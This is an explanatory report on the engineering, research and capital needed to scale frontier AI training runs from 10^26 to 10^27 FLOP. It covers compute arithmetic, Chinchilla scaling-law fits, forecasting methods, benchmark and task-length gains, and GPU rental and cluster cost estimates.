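# Is training the largest AI models mainly an engineering problem? What each tenfold increase in compute costs and demands

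## What a frontier training run is, and what the question asks

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI links tens of thousands of specialised chips and passes a very large amount of text and other data through them for weeks or months. This produces a file of numbers, which is the model. The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips carry out. The largest run with a public estimate took about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on the subject, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it grows tenfold about every seventeen months.

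The people who train the largest AI models and those who forecast this work disagree about what makes the next tenfold increase in compute hard. Some point to software and machines, others to a shortage of ideas, and others to money and chips. Anyone planning a run that large has to know who is right, because that determines what to secure first.

### What happens during a run

A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Their values are random at the start of pretraining, the first stage of training. Software cuts the training text into tokens (short words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures the model's error, and it rises as the probability assigned to the true next token falls. A second calculation then works backwards through the formula to find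 which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss. The software makes all of those changes at once and moves on to the next batch of text, typically millions of tokens. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. He adds that it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. In RL, the model receives a problem, works through perhaps thousands of steps and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, scoring and adjustment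 happen only after the attempt is over, so a long task yields little learning for the computation it uses.

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Even at a good working speed, a single H100 would need some 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the company spreads the model and the data over many chips. The chips have to combine their results at every update before the next can begin, and they lose time when they wait for memory, for the network or for a restart after a fault. Utilisation, or MFU, is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, and around 40% is respectable for a large run.

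All this describes the final training run, which produces the released model. Many smaller experiments come before it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that the large run is a bet, and the company wants to be sure of its method before starting it.

### Counting the operations

A short rule gives the compute of a pretraining run:

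training compute ≈ 6 x active parameters x tokens

To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. The backward calculation takes about twice as many, bringing the total to six. This rule omits some work, mainly comparing each token with the tokens before it, but the error is small for large models processing passages of ordinary length. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

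The word "active" is there because mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model that stores a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

The rule fits RL less well. Writing out an attempt needs only the forward calculation, about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes additional compute. The total depends on the number and length of the attempts, so it helps to know whether any compute figure for a recent model includes RL.

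### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

The GPT-3 and PaLM figures below come from the rule. The others are estimates by Epoch AI, which grades most of its figures by how much the developer has disclosed.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 x 10^23 | parameters and tokens |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5 x 10^24 | parameters and tokens |
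| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 x 10^25 | low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 x 10^25 | high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 x 10^25 | low precision |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 x 10^26 | high precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 x 10^26 | approximate |

GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, two years later, while Grok 3 used more than twenty times as much as GPT-4. Some of these gaps may be smaller or larger than they look, because when a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch AI often infers the compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to place a model in the right order of magnitude, but not much use for ranking two models within the same one.

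Little public information exists about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 was the first such model in Epoch AI's data, and Epoch's extrapolation pointed to about 30 by the start of 2027. A disclosure by Anthropic suggests some caution about such counts. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the company's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases far less, and that some of those models advanced the frontier. The figure includes RL, according to backslashN in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks the largest Claude models were probably exceptions that took more than 10^26.

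### Who says what is hard

Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, says the hardest problems are in infrastructure in Y Combinator's interview *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (September 2025). When Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him in May 2024, Joseph already managed more than 40 people who train Anthropic's language models. His experience is a good reason to believe him about where problems arise and where the working hours go, but it is weaker evidence that engineering limits progress. A team that already has the money and a working training recipe will find that most of the remaining work is engineering.

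Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, an interview with the investor Anjney Midha, argues that making better use of existing chips may matter more than getting new ones, the usual focus of debate. Its example is xAI, whose utilisation could be below 10%.

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the limit is ideas. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that from about 2020 to 2025, companies had a recipe that reliably gave better results with more compute and data. They loved it because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas nobody can order researchers to have an idea by a given date. But the data for pretraining is finite, and although RL can use a great deal of compute, he doubts that this is the most productive use of it. He thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise far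 worse than people do. He says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers," because he does not believe that a hundred times the scale would transform everything.

The Decoder (2025) reports that Sutskever has since clarified his view: scaling will keep bringing improvements without stalling, but something important will still be missing. So he could accept that a run of 10^27 would work and would beat one of 10^26. He disputes how far a series of such steps can go.

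Kaplan makes a different case for research. According to 机器之心, he holds that algorithmic progress (getting the same performance from less compute) has accounted for most of the growth in model capability in recent years, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run. If that is right, a company could skip the tenfold step for a while and lose little. Many small improvements to a known method would be enough, without the deep discoveries Sutskever is waiting for. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because the experiments needed to find those improvements use so much of it.

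That leaves money and chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* opens with the view that scale is the main factor in AI progress, and it reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Developers can grow faster than the chip supply for a time by taking a larger share of it, and they still have room to do so. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Once those developers hold most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

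*Turning compute into intelligence*, a 2026 Air Street Press interview with Ted Moskovitz, ends with the interviewer taking the opposite view, that spending was never the hard part and that anyone can buy more compute. Moskovitz leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, whose experiments reduce the uncertainty before a big run. But few companies can spend as much as Anthropic, which Epoch AI estimates spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

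### Engineering, research and capital

Part of this disagreement is about words. Colin Raffel's *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (2025) counts engineering as one of five camps, alongside model design, pretraining data, post-training and prompt writing. Raffel doubts that the work really divides this way, because good questions, such as which design changes make a model run faster on the hardware, involve more than one camp. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similarly mixed list in February 2026. In the transcript by Cockatoo, a transcription service, his ingredients for scaling include broad data, long training, a training objective that keeps working at any size, and numerical stability. A company can buy some of these and has to build others, but somebody has to think of a new objective before the company can build it.

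What a company knows when it begins is therefore a better guide to the kind of work it is doing than job titles or departments. Engineering is making a known method work at a new size. Research is finding a method that nobody has, or that a rival has kept secret. Capital is buying more of what already works. Suppose the loss suddenly shoots up halfway through a run. If the team can fix it by implementing a published technique across a very large number of chips, that is engineering. If no known technique helps, the team is doing research.

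These definitions make the claim testable. An input is necessary if the tenfold step would fail when that input stays at the level that was enough for the last run and the others grow as much as they need to. The step fails if the run cannot finish in a reasonable time, or if the new model is hardly better than the old one. More than one input may be necessary, and capital nearly always will be, since some machine has to do ten times the arithmetic. Engineering is the main problem only if it is both necessary and harder to obtain than the other two inputs.

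### A run of 10^26, and one of 10^27

Take a company that has completed a run of 10^26 FLOP and wants to do one of 10^27. By the rule above, 10^26 would pay for a model with 500 billion active parameters trained on about 33 trillion tokens. The company used H100 chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation:

- useful speed of one chip: 10^15 x 0.4 = 4 x 10^14 FLOP a second
- 100 days: 100 x 86,400 = 8.64 x 10^6 seconds
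- work of one chip in 100 days: 4 x 10^14 x 8.64 x 10^6 ≈ 3.46 x 10^21 FLOP
- chips for 10^26: 10^26 / (3.46 x 10^21) ≈ 29,000
- chips for 10^27: about 290,000

If capital stayed the same, the 29,000 chips would need 1,000 days, close to three years, and the model would be long out of date by the time it was finished. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but a tenfold increase is far too large to get that way. The company needs more chips or faster ones.

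A single site already has enough chips for the larger run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, enough to finish the run in about six weeks at the same utilisation. One site might have managed it even a year earlier. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives that number as the monthly capacity of the largest site at the time, which comes to at least 4 x 10^26 FLOP. Whether anyone will use a site this way soon is uncertain. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether a run of 10^27 FLOP will happen before June 2027. Nesov guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will use about 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP.

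If the engineering does not improve, utilisation may fall, because software that kept 29,000 chips busy can leave 290,000 waiting for one another. At 10% utilisation instead of 40%, the larger run would need about 1.16 million chips, four times as many, so the company could in principle make up for weak engineering by paying for more hardware. That would not help if the run kept crashing, or if a hidden fault corrupted the arithmetic and the model learned badly.

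Research is the hardest of the three to judge this way. With no new ideas, the company would run its old recipe at ten times the size, and the run would finish on schedule. The result would then depend on how much the old recipe still gains from ten times the compute. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to compute, are used to estimate that gain.

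## What a tenfold increase in compute buys

Loss falls along a smooth curve as training runs grow. The usual formula for that curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants estimated by the fit. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the loss added by limited model size, B/D^b is the loss added by limited data, and their sum is the reducible loss. Loss is measured in nats. At a loss of 1.88 nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the true next token is e^-1.88,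 or about 15%.

Compute ties N and D together, because it is about 6 x N x D. On a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with 1% less data. The first penalty then falls by about a% of its value and the second rises by about b%. The best split is the one where these changes cancel:

a x (A/N^a) = b x (B/D^b)

So at the best split the two penalties keep the same ratio at every budget, which means that N^a and D^b grow in proportion. Since N x D grows in proportion to compute C, it follows that:

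- N grows as C^(b/(a+b))
- D grows as C^(a/(a+b))
- reducible loss falls as C^(-ab/(a+b))

The published constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give an exponent of 0.34 x 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore leaves 10^-0.154, or 70%, of the reducible loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a fault in that fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, for an exponent of 0.178, so a tenfold increase in compute leaves about 66% of the reducible loss. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the first fit was wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding b to 0.28 in print had made the predictions even worse. The old constants also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann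 and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their theory. The new constants resolve that discrepancy.

With the unrounded constants of both fits, the formula gives these values at the best split:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, 2022 fit | Reducible loss, 2024 refit | Fall from the row above, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.145 | 0.095 | |
| 10^26 | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
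| 10^27 | 0.071 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 10^28 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

Under the refit, each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the loss above the floor but a smaller amount, because the refit puts the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69, which leaves less to remove. The step to 10^27 lowers loss by 0.021 nats, compared with 0.030 under the original fit. Total loss falls from 1.88 to 1.86, or about 1%.

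Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each lowers the loss by less than the one before. Lowering it by another 0.021 nats after 10^27 FLOP would take about 50 times as much compute. These amounts are only illustrative, because the fixed-budget runs in the 2022 work stopped at 3 x 10^21 FLOP and used ordinary models and the data of the time. A company planning for 10^27 FLOP would fit the constants to its own training recipe.

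A run can also miss the best split between parameters and tokens without losing much. Under the refit, the best split for 10^26 FLOP is about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. The example run uses half as many parameters and twice as many tokens, but its reducible loss is only 3% higher, and its model is much cheaper to serve.

### The cost of a wrong law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a simpler curve two years before Chinchilla. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, total loss falls as C^-0.050, with no floor. On that curve, a tenfold increase in compute cuts total loss by 11%, about ten times the cut the refit predicts. Leaving out the floor made little difference over the range they tested, and they wrote that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. It matters a great deal at much larger compute, because their curve reaches about 1.32 nats at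 10^26, well below either of the later floors. The comparison is loose, since the two teams used different text and tokens.

Two papers give different advice on how to divide extra compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommends a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more data, while "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) recommends a little over three times more of each. The 2022 paper attributes the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and is normally lowered during training. The 2020 team used one schedule for all its runs and measured losses partway through, before the rate had come down. That made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many under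 100 million parameters.

The industry followed the 2020 advice for a while. GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the Chinchilla split is worth 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and about 4 times for one the size of PaLM, so Google could have reached PaLM's loss with about a quarter of the compute. The inefficiency came from the split between model size and data, not from the hardware, and a larger budget would not have fixed it. The newer advice has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found discrepancies of up to 15.2% in the model sizes behind the 2022 results, but correcting them hardly changes the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters.

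### Forecasting the large run from small ones

A laboratory makes its own forecast by training a series of increasingly large small-scale models with the recipe it plans to use, fitting the curve, checking it against a few runs left out of the fit, and extending it. The best-known public example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where the team fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at any of its results, and the final loss was very close to the forecast. At the same ratio, the largest run needed to forecast a 10^27 FLOP run would use 10^23 FLOP, which the example company's 29,000 chips could finish in under three hours.

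In a more recent case that is easier to check, the Marin Community, an open research group, trained a family of models called Delphi and registered a forecast before its largest run, of 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and its error was under 0.2%, according to the group's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the smaller models. The standard formula alone was less accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted that formula, the Chinchilla law, to 81 small Delphi runs and predicted seven larger ones with an average error of 0.149 nats, against 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast. The texts differ from those of 2022, but 0.149 is about seven times the gain that the refit predicts from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and 0.018 is nearly as large as that gain.

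The example company has an easier job because it already has a finished run of 10^26 and needs to extend the curve only tenfold. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of any error in the fitted slope grows with the logarithm of the distance from the last known point. But the forecast then depends heavily on the quality of the largest run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates how an error in one run affects the forecast for a simple power law. If five runs are spaced evenly from 10^22 to 10^26, and the loss of the largest is 1% too high because of a poor learning rate, the forecast for 10^27 is 0.8% too high. On a loss of 1.88, that is 0.015 nats, which is most of the gain the company is trying to predict.

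The formula may also be slightly wrong. Chinchilla's version adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which the two interact, as in an equation from the 2020 paper. On one large set of runs, this cut the prediction error by about two thirds for larger models and by more than half for longer training. It barely helped in the furthest extrapolation, except when the fit used a much smaller selection of runs, where the advantage was large.

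These forecasts assume that the large run resembles the small ones. A change in the training data or in how the parameters are updated can shift the whole loss curve, so that the small runs no longer predict the large run's loss. The forecast is still useful in that case, because if the loss drifts above the predicted line, the team has reason to look for a fault.

### From compute to benchmark scores

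Customers pay for finished work, and a model's loss is a poor guide to how much of that work it can do. OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Other abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

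The most extensive recent attempt is by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. It asks what score a developer can hope for, after the usual further training, from a given amount of pretraining compute. The data cover about 5,000 models that others had already evaluated and more than 2,000 that the team tested itself, on six benchmarks. Since many developers do a poor job with a good base model, the team estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute instead of the average. That upper edge follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute:

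score = y0 + H x S(c + k x log10 C)

S rises from 0 to 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. So the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute depends on the benchmark. It raises scores a lot on a benchmark where models are in the middle of the curve, and almost not at all on one that is far too hard for them or nearly solved.

To test whether such curves last, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and compared them with models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, new models kept exceeding the curve more often than expected. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the estimated upper edge of scores for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge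 and reasoning, it rose from 15% to 52%. Larger models kept their lead on MMLU-Pro, but in mathematics better training had let small models nearly catch up.

This is useful to the planner mostly as a guide to which abilities need size, and is weaker as a forecast for 10^27. To avoid extrapolating, the team tested its curves on newer models only within the compute range of the older ones. The S-curve also did only modestly better than a flat line that ignores compute, with an average calibration error of 2.2 percentage points against 3.6.

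*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributes 80 to 90% of differences in performance at the frontier to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold in the data. The choice of benchmark may explain why this seems to contradict Kaplan's view that better methods have dominated recent progress. Mertens measures performance by MMLU-Pro scores, and Zhang and colleagues found that size matters especially on that benchmark. Among smaller models, however, Mertens finds that some developers are up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others.

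Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task, as Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found by testing forecasts against past results. Performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts these different patterns with a small neural network trained on the histories of earlier models. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-curves. Planners most want forecasts for hard benchmarks, but small models score zero on these, so there is no curve to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the small models part of the solution, fits one law to both compute and the amount of help, and uses that law to predict scores without help.

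### From compute to task length

Because models eventually approach the maximum score on benchmarks, many forecasters prefer a measure with no maximum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It rates tasks, mostly in software, by how long skilled people take to do them, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, GPT-4 could handle tasks 36 times longer than GPT-3 could, and GPT-5 could handle tasks 25 times longer than GPT-4 could.

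The simplest way to estimate such gains is to plot task length against training compute for released models. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* does this and finds that task length grows fivefold with each tenfold increase in compute. With GPT models alone, it finds a 3.2-fold gain, from four data points. The estimate is rough because later models had better methods as well as more compute, so the slope combines the effects of both. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but handles much longer tasks, and across the whole sample, release date predicts task length better than compute does.

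Comparing models that share a training recipe avoids this problem. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* treats Meta's Llama 3 models as a natural experiment, because Meta released eight of them, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months. It draws a trend line through their benchmark scores and finds GPT-4.5 on or above it. However, the essay assumes that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, while Epoch AI estimates about three times as much.

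In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) look at the length of task a model can complete half the time. Using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they find that this length grows as compute^0.454 when methods stay fixed. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies it by 10^0.454, or about 2.8, which would take a model from ten-hour tasks to 28-hour tasks.

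This is probably the best available figure for the planner's question, but the evidence is thin. It consists of 30 data points from two model families, and the team inferred task length for the Qwen models from benchmark scores instead of measuring it. The largest models also fall below the line, which the Chinchilla formula partly explains. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same data, so the larger models had a smaller size penalty but the same data penalty. Correcting for this improves the line's fit, but some flattening remains, and a curve with diminishing returns fits better still. The gain from 10^26 to 10^27 could well be under 2.8-fold.

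We can also use the slope to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. GPT-4 took about 68 times the compute of GPT-3, which by this rule would have lengthened tasks about sevenfold. Something other than compute must account for the remaining factor of five. Whitfill and colleagues do a similar calculation for METR's data as a whole and conclude that better methods have been equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in compute every year. On that estimate, a company that kept its compute at 10^26 and waited for methods to improve would need about 22 months to match the tenfold increase. The 95% interval on the rate is very wide, corresponding to waits from under 8 months to about three and a half years.

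### Whether 1% off the loss is a lot

A fall of 0.021 nats can look trivial or enormous, depending on whether it is measured per token or over a long passage. It raises the probability of the true next token by about 2%. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 21 nats, so the larger model gives the whole passage more than a billion times the probability that the smaller model does.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports the large reading. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a better predictor, so he treats loss as the central measure of progress. GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics differ in loss by only 0.15 on OpenAI's own test data, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

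One argument for this view is that errors compound. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that fails at 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. If the failure rate falls by a third, in line with the fall in reducible loss, that number rises to about 105. The 2.8-fold gain that Whitfill and colleagues measured would require the failure rate to fall by nearly two thirds. That is possible if the model improves mainly on the difficult tokens, where the mistakes are. This improvement would be hard to see in the average loss over all tokens, because most of them are easy.

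Sceptics doubt that lower loss translates so directly into capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) points out that a difference in loss has an exact meaning for compressing text but may be a poor measure of general ability, since some skills improve smoothly with scale and others appear abruptly. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds a similar pattern in open-weight models, where reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall.

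These counterexamples mostly concern changes made after pretraining. They show that a company can improve its models a lot without lowering the loss, and they are a good reason not to rank different companies' models by loss. They don't show that a lower loss is worth little when the rest of the recipe stays the same, as it does in a tenfold step. In that case the evidence supports Pachocki's side, at least in direction. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that performance after RL is predictable from pretraining loss, and that the gains shrink as the loss flattens out. A planner can therefore expect the larger run to produce a clearly better model. The company can estimate how much better more reliably by putting its own smaller models through the same later training than by using any published formula.

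## What a tenfold increase costs

Estimating the cost of a training run starts with chip-hours. The example company needs about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP, using 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 690 million.

In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, according to an index of completed rentals reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the smaller run costs $190 million and the larger one $1.9 billion. The median advertised price was $3.53, but it comes from 36 listings for on-demand use, and nobody rents 290,000 chips on demand. Prices on long contracts are probably a better guide to what a large laboratory pays. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a one-year contract price of $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up almost 40% from a low of $1.70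 in October 2025.

A company starting now would more likely use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives their speed as about 2.5 x 10^15 operations a second, so 10^27 FLOP takes about 280 million chip-hours at the same utilisation. Hourly prices vary a lot by source. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, reports two index prices for early December, $6.62 and $8.92. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 for a week earlier.

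| Chip and hourly price | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $163 million | $1.6 billion |
| H100 at $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $190 million | $1.9 billion |
| B200 at $6.62 (lower index, December 2026) | $184 million | $1.8 billion |
| B200 at $8.92 (higher index, December 2026) | $248 million | $2.5 billion |
| B200 at $9.52 (implied price, November 2026) | $264 million | $2.6 billion |

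Renting the faster chip saves little or no money per operation, because its owner charges for the extra speed. But the larger run needs only 116,000 Blackwell chips for 100 days, instead of 290,000 H100s. The cost depends more on when a company rents than on which chip it chooses. The two December indices were at $5.52 and $6.38 three months earlier, so a company that waited those three months to rent would pay $300 million to $700 million more for the same 10^27 FLOP.

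### Four costs of the same model

Rental value is one of four figures that people quote as "the cost" of a model, and these figures can differ by a factor of ten.

The amortised cost charges a run for the value that the hardware loses while the run uses it, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Their formula for the hardware is:

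amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start x chip-hours / 8,760 x 0.14 x ln 10

Each year of use costs about a third of a chip's value, since 0.14 x ln 10 is 0.32. According to Nesov, a Blackwell chip cost about $55,000 in 2025, including its share of everything around it. The run's 280 million chip-hours are about 32,000 chip-years, so the hardware cost is 32,000 x $55,000 x 0.32, or about $560 million. Energy averaged 9% of the amortised cost in the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, which would bring the total to about $620 million. They found that rental prices were about twice the amortised cost on average. For this run the ratio is three or four, since a renter also pays for operations and the owner's profit, and the 2026 market has been tight.

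Building the cluster costs far more than using it for 100 days. At $55,000 each, 116,000 chips cost $6.4 billion. That may be low, since Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle site at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, and at that rate the capacity for this run would cost $14.5 billion. The ratio was even higher for GPT-4, at $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million in amortised cost.

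The total cost of developing a model also includes experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run alone, and that staff account for 29 to 49% of the total cost. With those ratios, the total for the example is between $1 billion and $5 billion.

| Figure, for 10^27 FLOP on Blackwell chips | Amount |
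|---|---|
| Rental value of the final run | $1.8 to 2.6 billion |
| Amortised hardware and energy, final run only | about $0.6 billion |
| Building the cluster | $6 billion or more |
| Total development, with hardware amortised | $1 to 5 billion |

A well-known misreading of such a figure concerns DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its reported training cost of $5.6 million drew wide attention in early 2025 because the model came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 96% of the hours. The report states that the figure leaves out earlier research and all experiments on model design, methods and data. The figure also leaves out staff and the price of the 2,048 chips, which would have been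 about $90 million at the $45,000 per H100 that Nesov gives for a large cluster.

So $5.6 million is the rental value of one final run, and that run was small. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, it took 6 x (3.7 x 10^10) x (1.48 x 10^13) ≈ 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of 10^26. At DeepSeek's price per operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.7 billion, nearly the same as in the table above. DeepSeek's methods produced a strong model with little compute, which is an achievement, but they did not lower the price of compute.

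*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 takes 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes a lower rental price for GPUs.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, cites DeepSeek's number as an example of the usual practice and gives elapsed time instead. Some of that time would not be counted in the cost of pretraining. Because the theory of RL is still limited, the team had to run several experiments to find good settings for each base model. Another tuning step needed only about 18 hours of computing per sweep of settings but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

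### Six times the money per step, or ten

Cottier and colleagues also found that the amortised cost of a final training run has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They studied models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and estimated each run's cost from chip prices, chip-hours and energy. The growth rate is the same in their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, which covers 45 models, and in a later version of the paper, which covers 41. It hardly changes when they use rental prices instead, but rises to about threefold when they exclude models trained on Google's own chips, whose value they had to guess because Google does not sell them.

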